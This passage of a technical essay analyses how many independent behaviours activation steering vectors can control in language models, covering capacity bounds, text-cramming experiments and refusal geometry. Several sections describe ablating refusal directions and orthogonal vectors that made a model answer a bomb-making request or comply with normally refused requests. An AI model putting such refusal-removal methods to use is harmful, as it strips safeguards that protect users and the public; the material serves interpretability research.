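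Perpendicular readouts need n dimensions, but Bangachev and colleagues prove that on the order of k log(n/k) are both necessary and enough for a margin of order 1/√k. Their main upper bound has log n in place of log(n/k). To prove it, they reverse every readout direction whose behaviour should be off. A push of length 1 can then bring all the inner products to at least m exactly when no weighted average of the resulting vectors is shorter than m. Reducing the dimension therefore keeps the margin as long as these averages don't become too short. There are infinitely many of them, but each lies within 1/√T of a plain average of only T vectors, and there are at most (2n)^T plain averages. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection preserves all their lengths in a dimension proportional to T log n. T has to be of order 1/m², which is about 4k for the best margin, so the dimension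 is of order k log n.

The same theorem applies when only N particular combinations are needed. If N is smaller than n, log N replaces log n in the formula for the required dimension. The dimension can fall further if those combinations allow a margin larger than 1/(2√k).

A margin also makes some larger combinations reachable. Bangachev and colleagues show that if every set of k behaviours has a push with margin m around a threshold of zero, then every set of up to k + 2km/(1 − m) behaviours has a push that makes the active readouts at least as high as the inactive ones. The proof adds up the pushes for all subsets of size k. With k = 100 and m = 0.05, the result covers sets of up to 110 behaviours, but it doesn't guarantee a margin for the larger sets.

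### Numbers for random readouts

The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so it gives no limit for 4,096 dimensions. For random readout directions, a method that the physicist Elizabeth Gardner introduced in 1988 does give an estimate for a typical combination. Let z be a random number from the standard bell curve, let x₊ stand for x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and let κ be the threshold divided by the typical size of a random readout under the push. In high dimensions, a typical combination with k behaviours on is reachable if some κ satisfies

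k·E[(κ + z)₊²] + (n − k)·E[(z − κ)₊²] < d,

where E denotes the average over z. For κ = 0 both averages are 1/2 and the condition becomes n < 2d, which is the halfway point in Cover's count. For a million behaviours in 4,096 dimensions the best κ is about 2.7, and the condition holds up to about k = 420. That is more than ten times the 37 behaviours that fixed vectors allow for most combinations.

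To include a margin γ, one replaces κ by κ + γ√d in the first average and by κ − γ√d in the second. The largest margins are then:

| Active behaviours k | Margin with random readouts, d = 4,096 | Best margin in any dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 420 | about 0 | 0.024 |

With 4,096 random dimensions, the margin is close to the best possible when ten behaviours are active and half the best possible when a hundred are. These figures are for typical combinations, and the worst combinations have smaller margins.

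### The free-embedding experiment

Weller and colleagues also tested how many combinations an optimiser can fit into a small space. They dispensed with the language model and let the optimiser adjust all query and document vectors directly, which they call free embeddings. For k = 2 and a given d, they asked for every pair of documents to come out on top for its own query. They raised the number of documents by one at a time until the optimiser could no longer get every pair right. It first failed at 10 documents for d = 4, 36 for d = 10, 120 for d = 20, 261 for d = 30 and 626 for d = 45. A cubic fits these results closely (r² = 0.999):

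n = −10.5322 + 4.0309d + 0.0520d² + 0.0037d³.

Extrapolating the formula gives a limit of about 4 million documents at d = 1,024 and about 250 million at d = 4,096. Weller and colleagues conclude that even the largest embeddings can't represent every pair of documents on the web. Taken at face value, the formula implies that about 640 dimensions would be enough to switch on any two of a million behaviours.

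The cubic fit is a weak basis for predictions at d = 4,096, which is about 91 times the largest d measured, 45. The cubic term accounts for about half of the fitted value at d = 45 but nearly all of it at d = 4,096. The last measurements also rise unevenly, by 40, 60 and 21 documents over three successive steps of d.

The experiment by Weller and colleagues measured what one training method could find, not what the space allows. For pairs (k = 2), the 2k + 1 theorem guarantees that five dimensions are enough for any number of documents. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that without a margin the required dimension depends only on k, but object that the construction needs unlimited precision in general. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with two losses. With InfoNCE, which Weller and colleagues had used, the dimension needed grew similarly with the number of documents. With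 a sigmoid loss, which scores each query–document pair separately against a common threshold, the optimiser needed close to five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. The sigmoid loss also produced larger margins than InfoNCE in all three dimensions they compared (6, 18 and 30).

They suggest that the sigmoid loss works better because it reaches its minimum at the desired arrangement. In their version of InfoNCE, the two relevant documents compete with each other, so the loss can't reach zero even when both rank above all the others. Weller and colleagues' printed formula adds up the scores of the relevant documents first, so this explanation may not apply exactly to their runs. Either way, the cubic growth depends on the training method, so we can't use it as a limit on steering.

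A trained model may also fail to represent combinations that the space has room for. Weller and colleagues wrote 46 short texts about people's likes and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X", each with two correct texts. Free embeddings can represent all pairs of 46 texts in 12 dimensions, but the best single-vector model they tested, with 4,096 dimensions, placed only 54% of the correct texts in the top two. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) cites later studies that attribute the difficulty of this data set mainly to failures of learning rather than to geometry.

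Steering differs from both tests. Someone who knows the readout directions can use a linear program to compute the push for a combination, so they don't need a trained encoder. But they can't change the readout directions, whereas the optimiser in the free-embedding experiment could.

### Why fixed vectors need more dimensions

Garg and colleagues showed that on/off control of every combination takes roughly k² dimensions if each behaviour has one fixed vector and the vectors of the active behaviours are added together. This is consistent with the 2k + 1 theorem, because the Fourier construction uses a vector designed for the whole combination.

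Adding two waves that each switch on one behaviour does not always switch on both. Suppose two behaviours lie 40 degrees apart on the circle, at angles φ_1 and φ_2. The wave cos(θ − φ_1) − cos δ switches on only the first, and the corresponding wave for φ_2 switches on only the second. When δ is small, the first wave is barely above zero at φ_1 and the second is about −0.23, so their sum is negative there and, by symmetry, at φ_2. The sum therefore leaves both behaviours off. Multiplying the two waves and reversing the sign gives a wave that switches on both, and its coefficients depend on both angles together.

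The argument behind the k² bound also fails when the push can be chosen freely, because a correction can cancel the cross-talk that would otherwise move a readout across its threshold. Bangachev and colleagues use a result from compressed sensing to construct this correction for random readouts. The construction starts with a vector that gives the active readouts the right values, then cancels the largest unwanted readouts, then the smaller errors this introduces, and so on. The final push has bounded length, sets every active readout to 1/√k and keeps every inactive one within 1/(4√k) of zero.

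Most of the reduction in dimensions comes from choosing the push afresh for each combination, not from accepting a smaller margin. When fixed vectors have enough dimensions, the sum of k nearly perpendicular unit vectors has a length of about √k and active readouts near 1, so its margin relative to its length is of order 1/√k. Choosing the push afresh lowers the requirement from about k² to about k log(n/k) dimensions at a margin of the same order. Giving up the margin then lowers it to 2k + 1. With fixed vectors, giving up the margin doesn't remove the quadratic growth, because the bound of Garg and colleagues already applies to thresholds with no margin.

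Computing a new push for each combination requires estimates of all million readout directions, including those of the behaviours that should stay off. By contrast, people can make a fixed vector for one behaviour from contrasting prompts without knowing anything about the others. An error of length e in an estimated readout direction can shift that readout by up to e for a push of length 1. With 100 active behaviours and random readouts, the margin is 0.025, so an error of more than 2.5% of a readout direction's length can put a behaviour on the wrong side of its threshold.

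## How many bits of control one vector carries

With unlimited precision and later layers that could compute any function, a single number could control a million on/off behaviours. Noise and rounding prevent this by leaving only finitely many vectors with reliably different effects. If there are N such vectors, each carries log₂ N bits. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov et al., 2026) measured about 4,400 bits for one vector of 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B. Choosing 37 behaviours out of a million takes only about 600 bits, so when people add up fixed steering vectors, cross-talk limits them long before information capacity does.

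### Why counting real numbers is not enough

Let s be a number between 0 and 1, written in binary, and let behaviour i be on exactly when the i-th digit of s after the point is 1. With three behaviours, s = 0.101 switches on the first and the third. The first million digits can encode any on/off combination of a million behaviours, and infinitely many digits remain.

This is consistent with the earlier limits on on/off combinations, which assumed linear readouts. As s runs from 0 to 1, a linear readout crosses its threshold at most once, whereas digit i switches 2^i − 1 times. Those limits come from what the readouts can do, and the vector's dimension alone doesn't limit the number of combinations.

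Noise makes the scheme impractical, because an error of about 2^(−m) in s scrambles the digits after roughly the m-th and leaves only about m behaviours under control. Spreading a million binary digits over 4,096 numbers would still require each number to hold about 244 of them reliably.

Language models usually use 16 bits per number. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov et al., 2025) uses this to cap the capacity of a d-dimensional vector at 16d bits, whatever the decoder. For d = 4,096, that is 65,536 bits. The usable amount is smaller because most of the possible values in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, are far too large or too small to serve as activations. Bfloat16 is also coarse, with values between 1 and 2 spaced 1/128 apart, so adding 0.003 to an activation of 1 leaves it at 1.

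Besides rounding, steering is noisy because readout directions vary from prompt to prompt and the person steering knows them only approximately. The two formulas below treat all of this noise as a shift in the push.

### Two limits from noise

Suppose that pushes have length at most R and that noise can shift a push by up to r in any direction. Two pushes are reliably different only if they are at least 2r apart. By the same volume comparison as for the margin bound in the previous section, there can be at most ((R + r)/r)^d such pushes. The number of bits is therefore at most

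d log₂(1 + R/r).

For d = 4,096, this is 4,096 bits if the push is as long as the noise, and about 14,200 bits if the push is ten times as long.

Random noise allows a sharper formula, which Claude Shannon published in the late 1940s. Let the noise be independent in each dimension and follow a bell curve, with typical total length r. In a high-dimensional space such noise is almost perpendicular to the push, so the shifted push has a length of about √(R² + r²), not R + r. Dividing the volume of a ball of that radius by the volume of a ball of radius r gives (1 + R²/r²)^(d/2) pushes, or

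(d/2) log₂(1 + SNR) bits,

where SNR = R²/r² is the signal-to-noise ratio. Shannon proved that one can come close to this number with very few errors when d is large, by choosing the pushes at random and decoding them optimally.

For d = 4,096, the formula gives 2,048 bits at an SNR of 1, about 7,100 at 10 and about 13,600 at 100. The number of bits grows only logarithmically with the vector's strength, so setting a million behaviours on or off independently would take an SNR of about 10^147. Extra dimensions help much more, provided that the later layers respond to them. If the output depended on only 100 of the 4,096 directions, a vector that would otherwise carry 2,048 bits would carry about 270, even if its whole length lay in those 100 directions.

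### Reproducing text from one vector

Kuratov and colleagues measured how much of this capacity a real model can use. They placed one trainable vector in front of a text, where the embedding of an extra token would go, and kept the model's weights fixed. For each text, they adjusted the vector by gradient descent to make the model predict the text's tokens. The model predicted each token from the vector and the correct earlier tokens, even if it had gotten some of those wrong (teacher forcing). They counted a text length as possible if the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly.

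Llama 3.1 8B reached 1,568 tokens for excerpts from books but only 792 for random words. The two results are close when measured in bits. A token to which the model gives probability p has a surprisal of log₂(1/p) bits, and the information gain is the total surprisal of the text without the vector minus the total with it. Kuratov and colleagues found average gains of 4,866 bits for books, 4,769 for fan fiction too recent to be in the training data and 4,541 for random words. The vector can encode longer excerpts from books because the model can already predict much of their text.

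These bits are comparable with the bits in Shannon's formula. A text with a total surprisal of 4,400 bits is one of roughly 2^4,400 comparable texts, so a vector that selects it carries roughly 4,400 bits of control.

The three Llama models that Kuratov and colleagues tested, with 2,048, 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions, gained between 1.0 and 1.2 bits per dimension on books. The four Pythia models, an older family, gained only 0.3 to 0.5, so the number of dimensions alone doesn't determine the capacity. Kuratov and colleagues list the middle Llama model with 4,096 dimensions, but *Memory Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2025) gives the correct figure of 3,072.

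More vectors carry more text. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 7,168 tokens with 16 trainable vectors, 14 times as many as with one vector. Stanislav Fort reported in 2023 that the length of output a person could dictate grew in proportion to the number of activation dimensions they controlled. Vectors at separate layers also add capacity. Tarasov and colleagues trained one vector for each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, and the model reproduced 4,096 tokens, about ten times as many as with a single input vector in their own test.

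### A stricter test

A model can reach 99% accuracy under teacher forcing and still fail completely when it generates text freely. Tarasov and colleagues found that the errors under teacher forcing fall mostly on the first two tokens, so a model generating freely continues from its own wrong tokens and never returns to the target text. In one set of runs, Llama 3.1 8B predicted 99.1% of tokens correctly under teacher forcing but only 0.4% when generating freely.

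Their method, progressive cramming, requires the vector to reproduce every token correctly. It trains a vector to reproduce the first token of a text, then the first two, and so on, each time starting from the previous vector. It stops when 1,000 optimisation steps are not enough to add the next token, or after 10,000 steps in total. In four models, more surprising tokens took more steps, with rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.59. This again suggests that how much text a vector can hold depends more on the text's information content in bits than on its length.

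The table gives averages over 50 book excerpts. The last column covers runs where a learned projection produced the vector from between a few dozen and a few hundred numbers.

| Model | d | Tokens | Bits | Bits per dimension | Bits with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 1,438 | 4,391 | 1.07 | 4,814 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 430 | 1,639 | 0.80 | 1,874 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 2,048 | 335 | 1,208 | 0.59 | 3,271 |
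| Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 214 | 783 | 0.31 | 2,141 |

Even passing this test did not guarantee accurate free generation. Tarasov and colleagues list perfect free generation among their main results, but in an appendix they report that Llama 3.1 8B reproduced only 68.5% of the tokens. A token passes the test if its logit exceeds the runner-up's by any amount. The attention software adds numbers in a different order for texts of different lengths, and the resulting rounding differences can flip near-ties. An early flip then makes many of the later tokens wrong.

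When they required each correct logit to lead by a margin of 1, and trained hardest on the tokens that fell short, free generation was perfect, but the average length dropped from 1,438 tokens to 700. They prefer to make the software add in the same order during training and generation, which doesn't reduce the length. That would remove this source of noise, but steering would still have to work despite variation between prompts.

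### Why 1.1 bits per dimension is not a ceiling

The figure of 4,391 bits is what one optimiser found within a fixed number of steps. The results with the projection are good evidence that better vectors exist. Training adjusts the projection too, so the projection can still produce any vector in the space and changes only the path of the optimisation. It raised the gain for SmolLM2 from 1,208 to 3,271 bits, or from 0.6 to 1.6 per dimension. For Llama 3.1 8B, a penalty that kept the first four layers' states close to their values without the vector raised the gain to 5,605 bits, or 1.4 per dimension. For Pythia 1.4B, even the plain version of progressive cramming found twice as many bits as Kuratov and colleagues had, under a stricter test.

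The figure also depends on the texts. The standard deviation across the 50 excerpts was 1,408 bits, and ten excerpts in a smaller experiment with the same learning rate averaged only 3,028 bits.

Information gain can also understate what a vector does, because it depends on the model's confidence as well as its top choice. Tarasov and colleagues changed the training loss so that each correct token needed only a narrow lead over the alternatives. Llama 3.1 8B then reproduced 1,557 tokens with a gain of only 2,141 bits, since it gave the correct tokens lower probabilities.

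The result also depends on the decoder. Tarasov and colleagues cut Llama 3.1 8B down to its first four layers and briefly retrained it. The input vector still had 4,096 dimensions, but the model reproduced only 400 tokens. Even the full model's 4,391 bits are only 7% of the 65,536 that the number format allows. Duplication may explain part of this shortfall, since both groups found very different vectors that produce the same text.

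### Cross-talk or information

Specifying which k of n behaviours are active takes log₂(n choose k) bits. The table compares this with the measured 4,391 bits, using the values of k from earlier sections for n = 1,000,000 and d = 4,096.

| Way of steering | Active behaviours k | Bits needed | Share of 4,391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed random vectors, every combination | 4 | 75 | 2% |
| fixed random vectors, most combinations | 37 | 594 | 14% |
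| new push each time, margin 0.025 | 100 | 1,468 | 33% |
| new push each time, almost no margin | 420 | 5,300 | 121% |
| Fourier readouts, vanishing margin | 2,047 | 21,200 | 483% |

With fixed vectors, cross-talk is the tighter limit, since Shannon's formula gives 594 bits at an SNR of only 0.22. The 594-bit figure depends little on the number of candidate behaviours, n. Multiplying the estimated d/(8 ln n) active behaviours by the log₂ n bits needed to name each one gives d/(8 ln 2), or 0.18 bits per dimension for any n. The order of the names doesn't matter, so the actual figure is slightly lower, at 0.15 for the million behaviours, which is about a seventh of what Tarasov and colleagues measured.

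If the person steering computes a new push for each combination, the two limits are close together. The measured 4,391 bits would be enough to name about 340 behaviours, while the geometry of random readouts allows about 420 without noise. The Fourier construction needs far more bits than anyone has measured for a vector of this size, which is consistent with its extremely narrow margins.

For graded behaviours, information can also be a tighter limit than dimension. In the exact linear picture, a vector of 4,096 numbers can set 4,096 behaviours to any strengths. If the vector carries 4,391 bits, each behaviour would get 1.07 bits, enough for about two distinguishable levels. At ten levels each, the same bits would cover about 1,300 behaviours.

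### From text to behaviour

These comparisons assume that bits that can specify a text could specify behaviours equally well. Reproducing a text is in some ways easier than producing a behaviour, but it is harder in that every token has to be right, whereas many texts count as terse or polite.

A model that generates one token at a time can build on the text it has already produced. *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (Mezentsev and Oseledets, 2025) removed this help by making frozen models output all the tokens at once. The input was one trained vector followed by copies of a second, so the models never saw any of the text. Llama 3.1 8B still produced 724 tokens of a book with at least 99% accuracy. But for natural text, the vectors typically carried only about half as much information as with token-by-token generation, and in some cases a fifth. A behaviour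 that has to show in the first few words has no long stretch of correct text to build on.

The length of the reply also sets a limit. The book excerpts gained about three bits per token. At that rate, a reply would need about 200 tokens to reveal which 37 of a million behaviours were on.

Both cramming studies also put the vector at the input, before all the layers, whereas people usually steer in the middle layers. The result for the shortened Llama model suggests that a vector has less capacity when fewer layers are left to decode it, but neither study measured the capacity of a single vector in the middle of a full model. They also didn't limit the vector's length, which steering has to do.

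A more serious difference is that each vector has to work for only one text, whereas steering vectors have to work on new prompts, and people want to reuse them in new combinations. Tarasov and colleagues tested something closer to this on SmolLM2. They trained a single projection from 256 numbers on 50 texts together, with separate values of those numbers for each text, and gained an average of 2,566 bits. When they kept the projection fixed and adjusted only the 256 numbers for 50 new texts, the gain fell to 36 bits, so directions that gave precise control over the first texts gave very little over the new ones.

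Independent control also requires small side effects, which reconstruction tests don't measure. To measure them, Tarasov and colleagues trained a vector to reproduce the opening text of each multiple-choice question, then placed the vector before that text. The vector was redundant because the model could still read the full question. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy nevertheless fell from 62% to 41% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, and from 64% to 43% on the science questions of ARC-Easy, where guessing on either test would give 25%. The texts are short, so the drop did not come from filling the vector to capacity.

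The effect was worse when the model had to write its answer. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, accuracy dropped to almost zero when the vector encoded the question and the worked examples before it. A random vector in the same place did little harm. Sastre and Rosá found a related problem. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced all their texts of up to about 240 tokens, each from a single vector, but they could not get the model to use the stored information for anything else without fine-tuning.

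Tarasov and colleagues traced the damage to the early layers by blocking attention to the vector in selected layers. Blocking it in the first several layers restored Llama's accuracy on HellaSwag but destroyed the reconstruction. Blocking it in the late layers, where the vector receives the most attention, changed little. The same early-layer effects therefore make the model reproduce the text and disrupt its other abilities.

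## Why the number of working directions is not the number of behaviours

The number of directions that steer a model can be much larger than the number of behaviours that can be steered independently. In 2024 a researcher found more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that all made the same model write code. A dictionary of directions can also contain many that steer nothing. The number of independently steerable behaviours is the rank of the table of effects BᵀA, which has a row for each behaviour and a column for each steering vector. If 800 vectors affect only one behaviour, the table has 800 columns but rank 1.

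### Eight hundred vectors for one behaviour

The model was Qwen1.5 1.8B, a chat model with d = 2,048. The experiment began with a search method by Mack and Turner, which looks for a vector of fixed length that, when added at layer 8, changes the activations at layer 16 as much as possible. One vector from this search made the model answer in Python. The researcher then looked for others with the same effect:

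1. Add the original vector at layer 8 and record the activations at layer 16, averaged over the tokens of one prompt.
2. Take a new vector and adjust it by gradient descent until its own layer-16 average is as close as possible to the recorded one.
3. After every adjustment, remove any component of the new vector that lies along the original or along a vector found earlier.
4. Keep the result and start again.

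This produced 1,558 vectors before the new ones shrank towards zero. The researcher tested them on a request for bomb-making instructions, which the model normally refuses. Nearly all the replies were code for vectors up to somewhere in the 800s. From about the 1,030th vector most replies were refusals or plain answers, and from about the 1,300th nearly all were refusals. For the first 700 or so vectors, the next-token probabilities were almost the same as with the original vector. The effect also carried over to other prompts.

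The researcher repeated the search for three more behaviours: replying as an alien species, posing a science or mathematics problem, and complying with requests that the model normally refuses. Judging by the outputs, about 800 vectors worked for the alien replies and about 800 for the problems. Together with the code vectors, there are about 2,400 vectors in a 2,048-dimensional space, so the three sets can't be linearly independent. At least one push built from one set can therefore also be built from the other two.

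### Overlap with one true direction

The simplest explanation is that the model has a single direction q for code and that each of the 800 vectors partly overlaps it. In the online discussion of the experiment, one commenter suggested a cosine of about 0.3 and argued that a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of such vectors. It has room for 11. If u_1, …, u_m are orthogonal unit vectors and q has length 1, then

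(u_1·q)² + … + (u_m·q)² ≤ 1,

because the left side is the squared length of the part of q that lies in the space they span. A cosine of 0.3 contributes 0.09 to the sum. For 800 vectors to share the same cosine with q, it can be at most 1/√800, or 0.035, which is not much more than the typical 0.022 for a random direction in 2,048 dimensions.

Another commenter corrected the claim with a bound that also covers nearly orthogonal vectors. Suppose m unit vectors have pairwise cosines of at most ε and each has a cosine of at least δ with q. Their sum has a squared length of at most m + m(m − 1)ε, but its component along q is at least mδ. Hence m²δ² ≤ m + m(m − 1)ε, and if ε is below δ²,

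m ≤ (1 − ε)/(δ² − ε).

With δ = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, this allows 12 vectors. The commenter got 23 because the proof counted each pair of vectors once, but each pair appears twice in the squared length.

If ε exceeds δ², the bound no longer applies. Suppose we take a million random unit vectors perpendicular to q in 4,096 dimensions, multiply each by 0.98 and add 0.2q. Each resulting vector has a cosine of 0.2 with q, while the largest cosine between any two of them is about 0.15. A million nearly orthogonal directions can therefore all steer the same behaviour, so fitting a million directions into the space does not by itself show that a million behaviours can be steered independently.

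### Lengths and averages

A cosine of 0.035 could still be enough if the vectors are long, and the orthogonal ones had a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original. When the researcher shortened some of the orthogonal vectors to 7, the model refused as usual.

Suppose code appears whenever the push moves the state by at least τ along q. The original vector then has a cosine of at least τ/7 with q, and each of the 800 others has a cosine of at least τ/20. The sum of squares gives τ²/49 + 800τ²/400 ≤ 1, so τ is at most 0.70. A random vector of length 20 typically moves the state by 0.44 along q, so at least 6% of random vectors of that length should also make the model write code, which would be easy to test.

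The averages are stronger evidence against this explanation. If every vector moves the state by at least τ along q, so does their average, so the average should also produce code, but it mostly did not. With the average of two vectors, the model sometimes wrote code and sometimes refused. With the average of three, it answered in ordinary prose, and with the average of 20, it refused.

A commenter pointed out that averaging n orthogonal vectors of equal length divides the length by √n. The average of 20 vectors of length 20 is therefore 4.5 long, and the single vectors had already failed at length 7. The researcher then multiplied the averages by √n to restore their length, and the model wrote code again. For the other behaviours, the rescaled averages worked less reliably, and those for science problems sometimes made the model comply with the request instead.

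So a single linear readout can't explain how the length of the push affects the response. The response may instead depend on the squared length of the push within a large subspace. Any sufficiently long vector in that subspace would then work, including the rescaled averages and the same vectors with their signs reversed, but there would still be only one behaviour with one strength.

The researcher offered two other explanations. The first is that models might store common features many times so they can combine them with different features. This was based on next-token probabilities, which suggested fewer vectors for aliens and science problems than for code, but the outputs later suggested about 800 for each. The second is that the vectors might be artificial inputs that never occur in ordinary use. Their length supports this, though their success on other prompts counts somewhat against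 it. A commenter proposed that each vector promotes a different token common in code, but the nearly identical next-token probabilities make that unlikely for the first 700 vectors.

### Vectors with the same first-order effect

Two different vectors can also steer identically because the later layers don't respond to the difference between them. Venkatesh and Kurapath call this non-identifiability, since no observation of the output can then single out one of the vectors as the true one. They consider someone who can read and change the activations at one layer, and make three assumptions:

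- the map from the activations to the logits is differentiable almost everywhere;
- the prompts vary enough for different levels of a trait to produce distinguishable activations;
- the Jacobian J of the logits has rank at least 1, so that steering can have an effect.

They prove that, within the linear approximation, every steering vector v has infinitely many equivalents that are not multiples of it. The proof is that J(v + v₀) = Jv for any vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0.

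The three assumptions don't guarantee that such a nonzero v₀ exists, because J can have rank d. If J has rank d but a lower effective rank, the vectors are only approximately equivalent. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and the same v₀ would have to work for every prompt.

For a single behaviour, the set of equivalent vectors is much larger, and the equivalence is exact. Every vector with the same value of b_i·v has the same first-order effect on behaviour i, which leaves d − 1 dimensions free. With d = 4,096, someone could find 4,096 linearly independent vectors that all raise politeness by the same amount. They would differ only in their side effects, and controlling behaviours independently is mostly a matter of getting those side effects right.

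Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B with five traits, including formality and truthfulness. For each trait, they took the mean difference over 50 pairs of prompts as v, added random unit vectors orthogonal to it and scored the outputs with classifiers. They measured the change with Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. Cohen's d averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. They also replaced v with the first principal component of the activations. Its cosine with v ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but Cohen's d stayed below 0.27.

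This is weak evidence for a large set of equivalent vectors. Two vectors steer alike only if both move the trait well away from its unsteered level, which comparing them with each other doesn't measure. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so when a vector at cosine −0.54 does as well as v, perhaps neither does much. With 50 random orthogonal directions, three of the ten trait-model combinations averaged above the 0.2 threshold. In an earlier version of the paper, which varied the type of prompt, all 24 combinations exceeded it.

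The earlier version also compared logits. Adding an orthogonal vector as long as v changed them between 0.49 and 0.90 times as much as replacing v with a random vector of that length. Adding the orthogonal vector moves the state by the length of v, whereas the replacement moves it by √2 times that length, so one would expect a ratio of about 0.71 even if the later layers responded equally to every direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath take ratios below 1 as support, but their six ratios average 0.70, close to that expected value.

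A null space does not explain the code vectors either. If they differed only by directions with no first-order effect, their average would have the same effect as each of them.

### How many dimensions refusal has

Refusal is a single behaviour, but several directions control it. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested this with two operations. One adds a vector to make the model refuse harmless requests. The other, directional ablation, stops it from refusing by removing the state's component along a unit vector r:

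h′ = h − (r·h)r.

They used gradient descent to find sets of perpendicular unit vectors such that every mixture with non-negative weights also controls refusal. The set of these mixtures is a cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions across the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As the dimension grew, the weakest of the 256 directions they sampled from each cone became less effective at controlling refusal, and this decline was faster in smaller models.

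One readout direction is enough to explain why adding any vector from a five-dimensional cone increases refusal. Let q be the equal mixture of the cone's five perpendicular vectors, scaled to length 1. Every direction in the cone has a cosine of at least 1/√5, or about 0.45, with q, so adding a vector along any of them raises the readout. Ablation is harder to explain with a single readout. If the state's refusal component points along q, ablating one of the five vectors leaves four fifths of the readout. Yet ablating a single direction often works, which suggests that later layers amplify the loss or that refusal depends on more than one readout.

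In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of dimensions, t, that reliably controls it. Using more dimensions should make both addition and ablation work better up to t, and should make little difference beyond it. They collected activation differences from 200 contrasting pairs, then used K-means clustering, principal components or singular vectors to extract 1, 2, 3 or 5 directions. They counted steering as successful if the reply showed the intended behaviour and was still coherent.

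One direction was enough to steer the refusals that safety training produces in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. Different extraction methods gave different directions that worked about equally well, which is consistent with working directions forming cones. Several directions can therefore work even when only one is needed.

Wang and colleagues also studied how models refuse harmless requests when instructed to refuse everything. They extracted directions for these refusals from pairs of refusing and helpful answers to the same question. Ablating even five of them barely reduced refusal in Llama, and in Qwen it reduced refusal but made the text incoherent. The directions for safety refusals had little effect on these refusals, although the replies look much the same. Whether "refusal" counts as one behaviour or two therefore depends on whether we classify replies by their wording or by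 what controls them.

The failure with five directions doesn't prove that this kind of refusal needs more than five. Wang and colleagues tested only subspaces from three extraction methods, and they took the activations from the end of a finished answer. A model that has just written a refusal may be in a different state from one that is about to refuse, so better-chosen examples might reveal a single direction that works.

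### Orthogonal directions that affect each other

Ablating a direction v leaves the component along a perpendicular direction r unchanged at that layer, because r·v = 0, but later layers can still link the two. Wollschläger and colleagues took the usual difference-of-means direction for refusal and trained a second direction perpendicular to it. They ablated each in turn on 128 harmful requests and measured the cosine between the state and the other direction at each layer. In both cases, this cosine fell in the later layers.

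They therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions satisfy it if ablating either one leaves the state's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They added a penalty for such changes to the training and found several directions that nearly satisfied the condition and still controlled refusal. Each new direction was trained to be independent of all earlier ones, and the later ones worked less well, though still clearly better than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several directions together reduced refusal more than ablating one, and ablating four or more outperformed the difference of means.

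This is reasonable evidence that more than one mechanism contributes to refusal. But the directions are independent only in how the model represents them. They all change the same output, so they share a row in the table of effects. A fourth direction for refusal doesn't help someone control refusal and flattery separately unless its side effects on flattery differ from those of the other three.

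*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes three nearly orthogonal features that can substitute for one another. Suppressing any one of them left a model's performance on unrelated tasks intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength reduced its answers to placeholder text. Random directions that distorted the state equally did not cause this damage in any of three models. Testing the features one at a time would suggest that none of them matters.

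### Features that steer nothing

Counting the features in a sparse autoencoder can overstate the number of behaviours that can be steered. Researchers usually label each feature by the text that activates it, which doesn't show whether adding its direction changes the output.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to particular tokens, from output features, which make particular tokens more likely. To score a feature's effect on output, they find the 20 tokens its direction would promote most if it fed straight into the output layer, then amplify the feature on a neutral prompt. The output score is roughly the highest probability that any of those tokens reaches. They sampled 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in all. About 60% had an output score below 0.01. High scores appeared mainly in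 the last third of the layers, and few features scored high on both input and output.

The remaining 40% only approximates the share of features that steer, because the score covers only the next token after one prompt, and only tokens that the feature promotes directly. A feature in a middle layer could change the tone of a whole paragraph through later layers and still score near zero. The score is useful for choosing features, but less so than the headline improvement of two to three times suggests, because that figure compares the filtered features with scores published in an earlier benchmark. In Arad and colleagues' own rerun, filtering raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31.

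*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives a direct count for an image model, reporting that 1,322 of 12,000 features were steerable at a threshold of 0.10, about 100 of them "perfectly".

A much larger share of features work for steering when researchers select them in advance. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, kept the 300 features that differed most between safety-related and neutral prompts, then dropped those with no measurable effect on the output. They called a feature steerable if steering it at some strength up to 20 raised the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points.

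| Study and model | Features tested | Criterion | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arad and colleagues, Gemma 2 | 6,800, random | output score of at least 0.01 | about 40% |
| *Steering CLIP's vision transformer*, CLIP | 12,000 | steerability of at least 0.10 | 11% |
| Khan and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 100, selected | 10 points more refusal | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 75, selected | 10 points more refusal | 97% |
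| Khan and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 100, selected | 10 points more refusal | 54% |
| Khan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 300, selected | 10 points more refusal | 100% |

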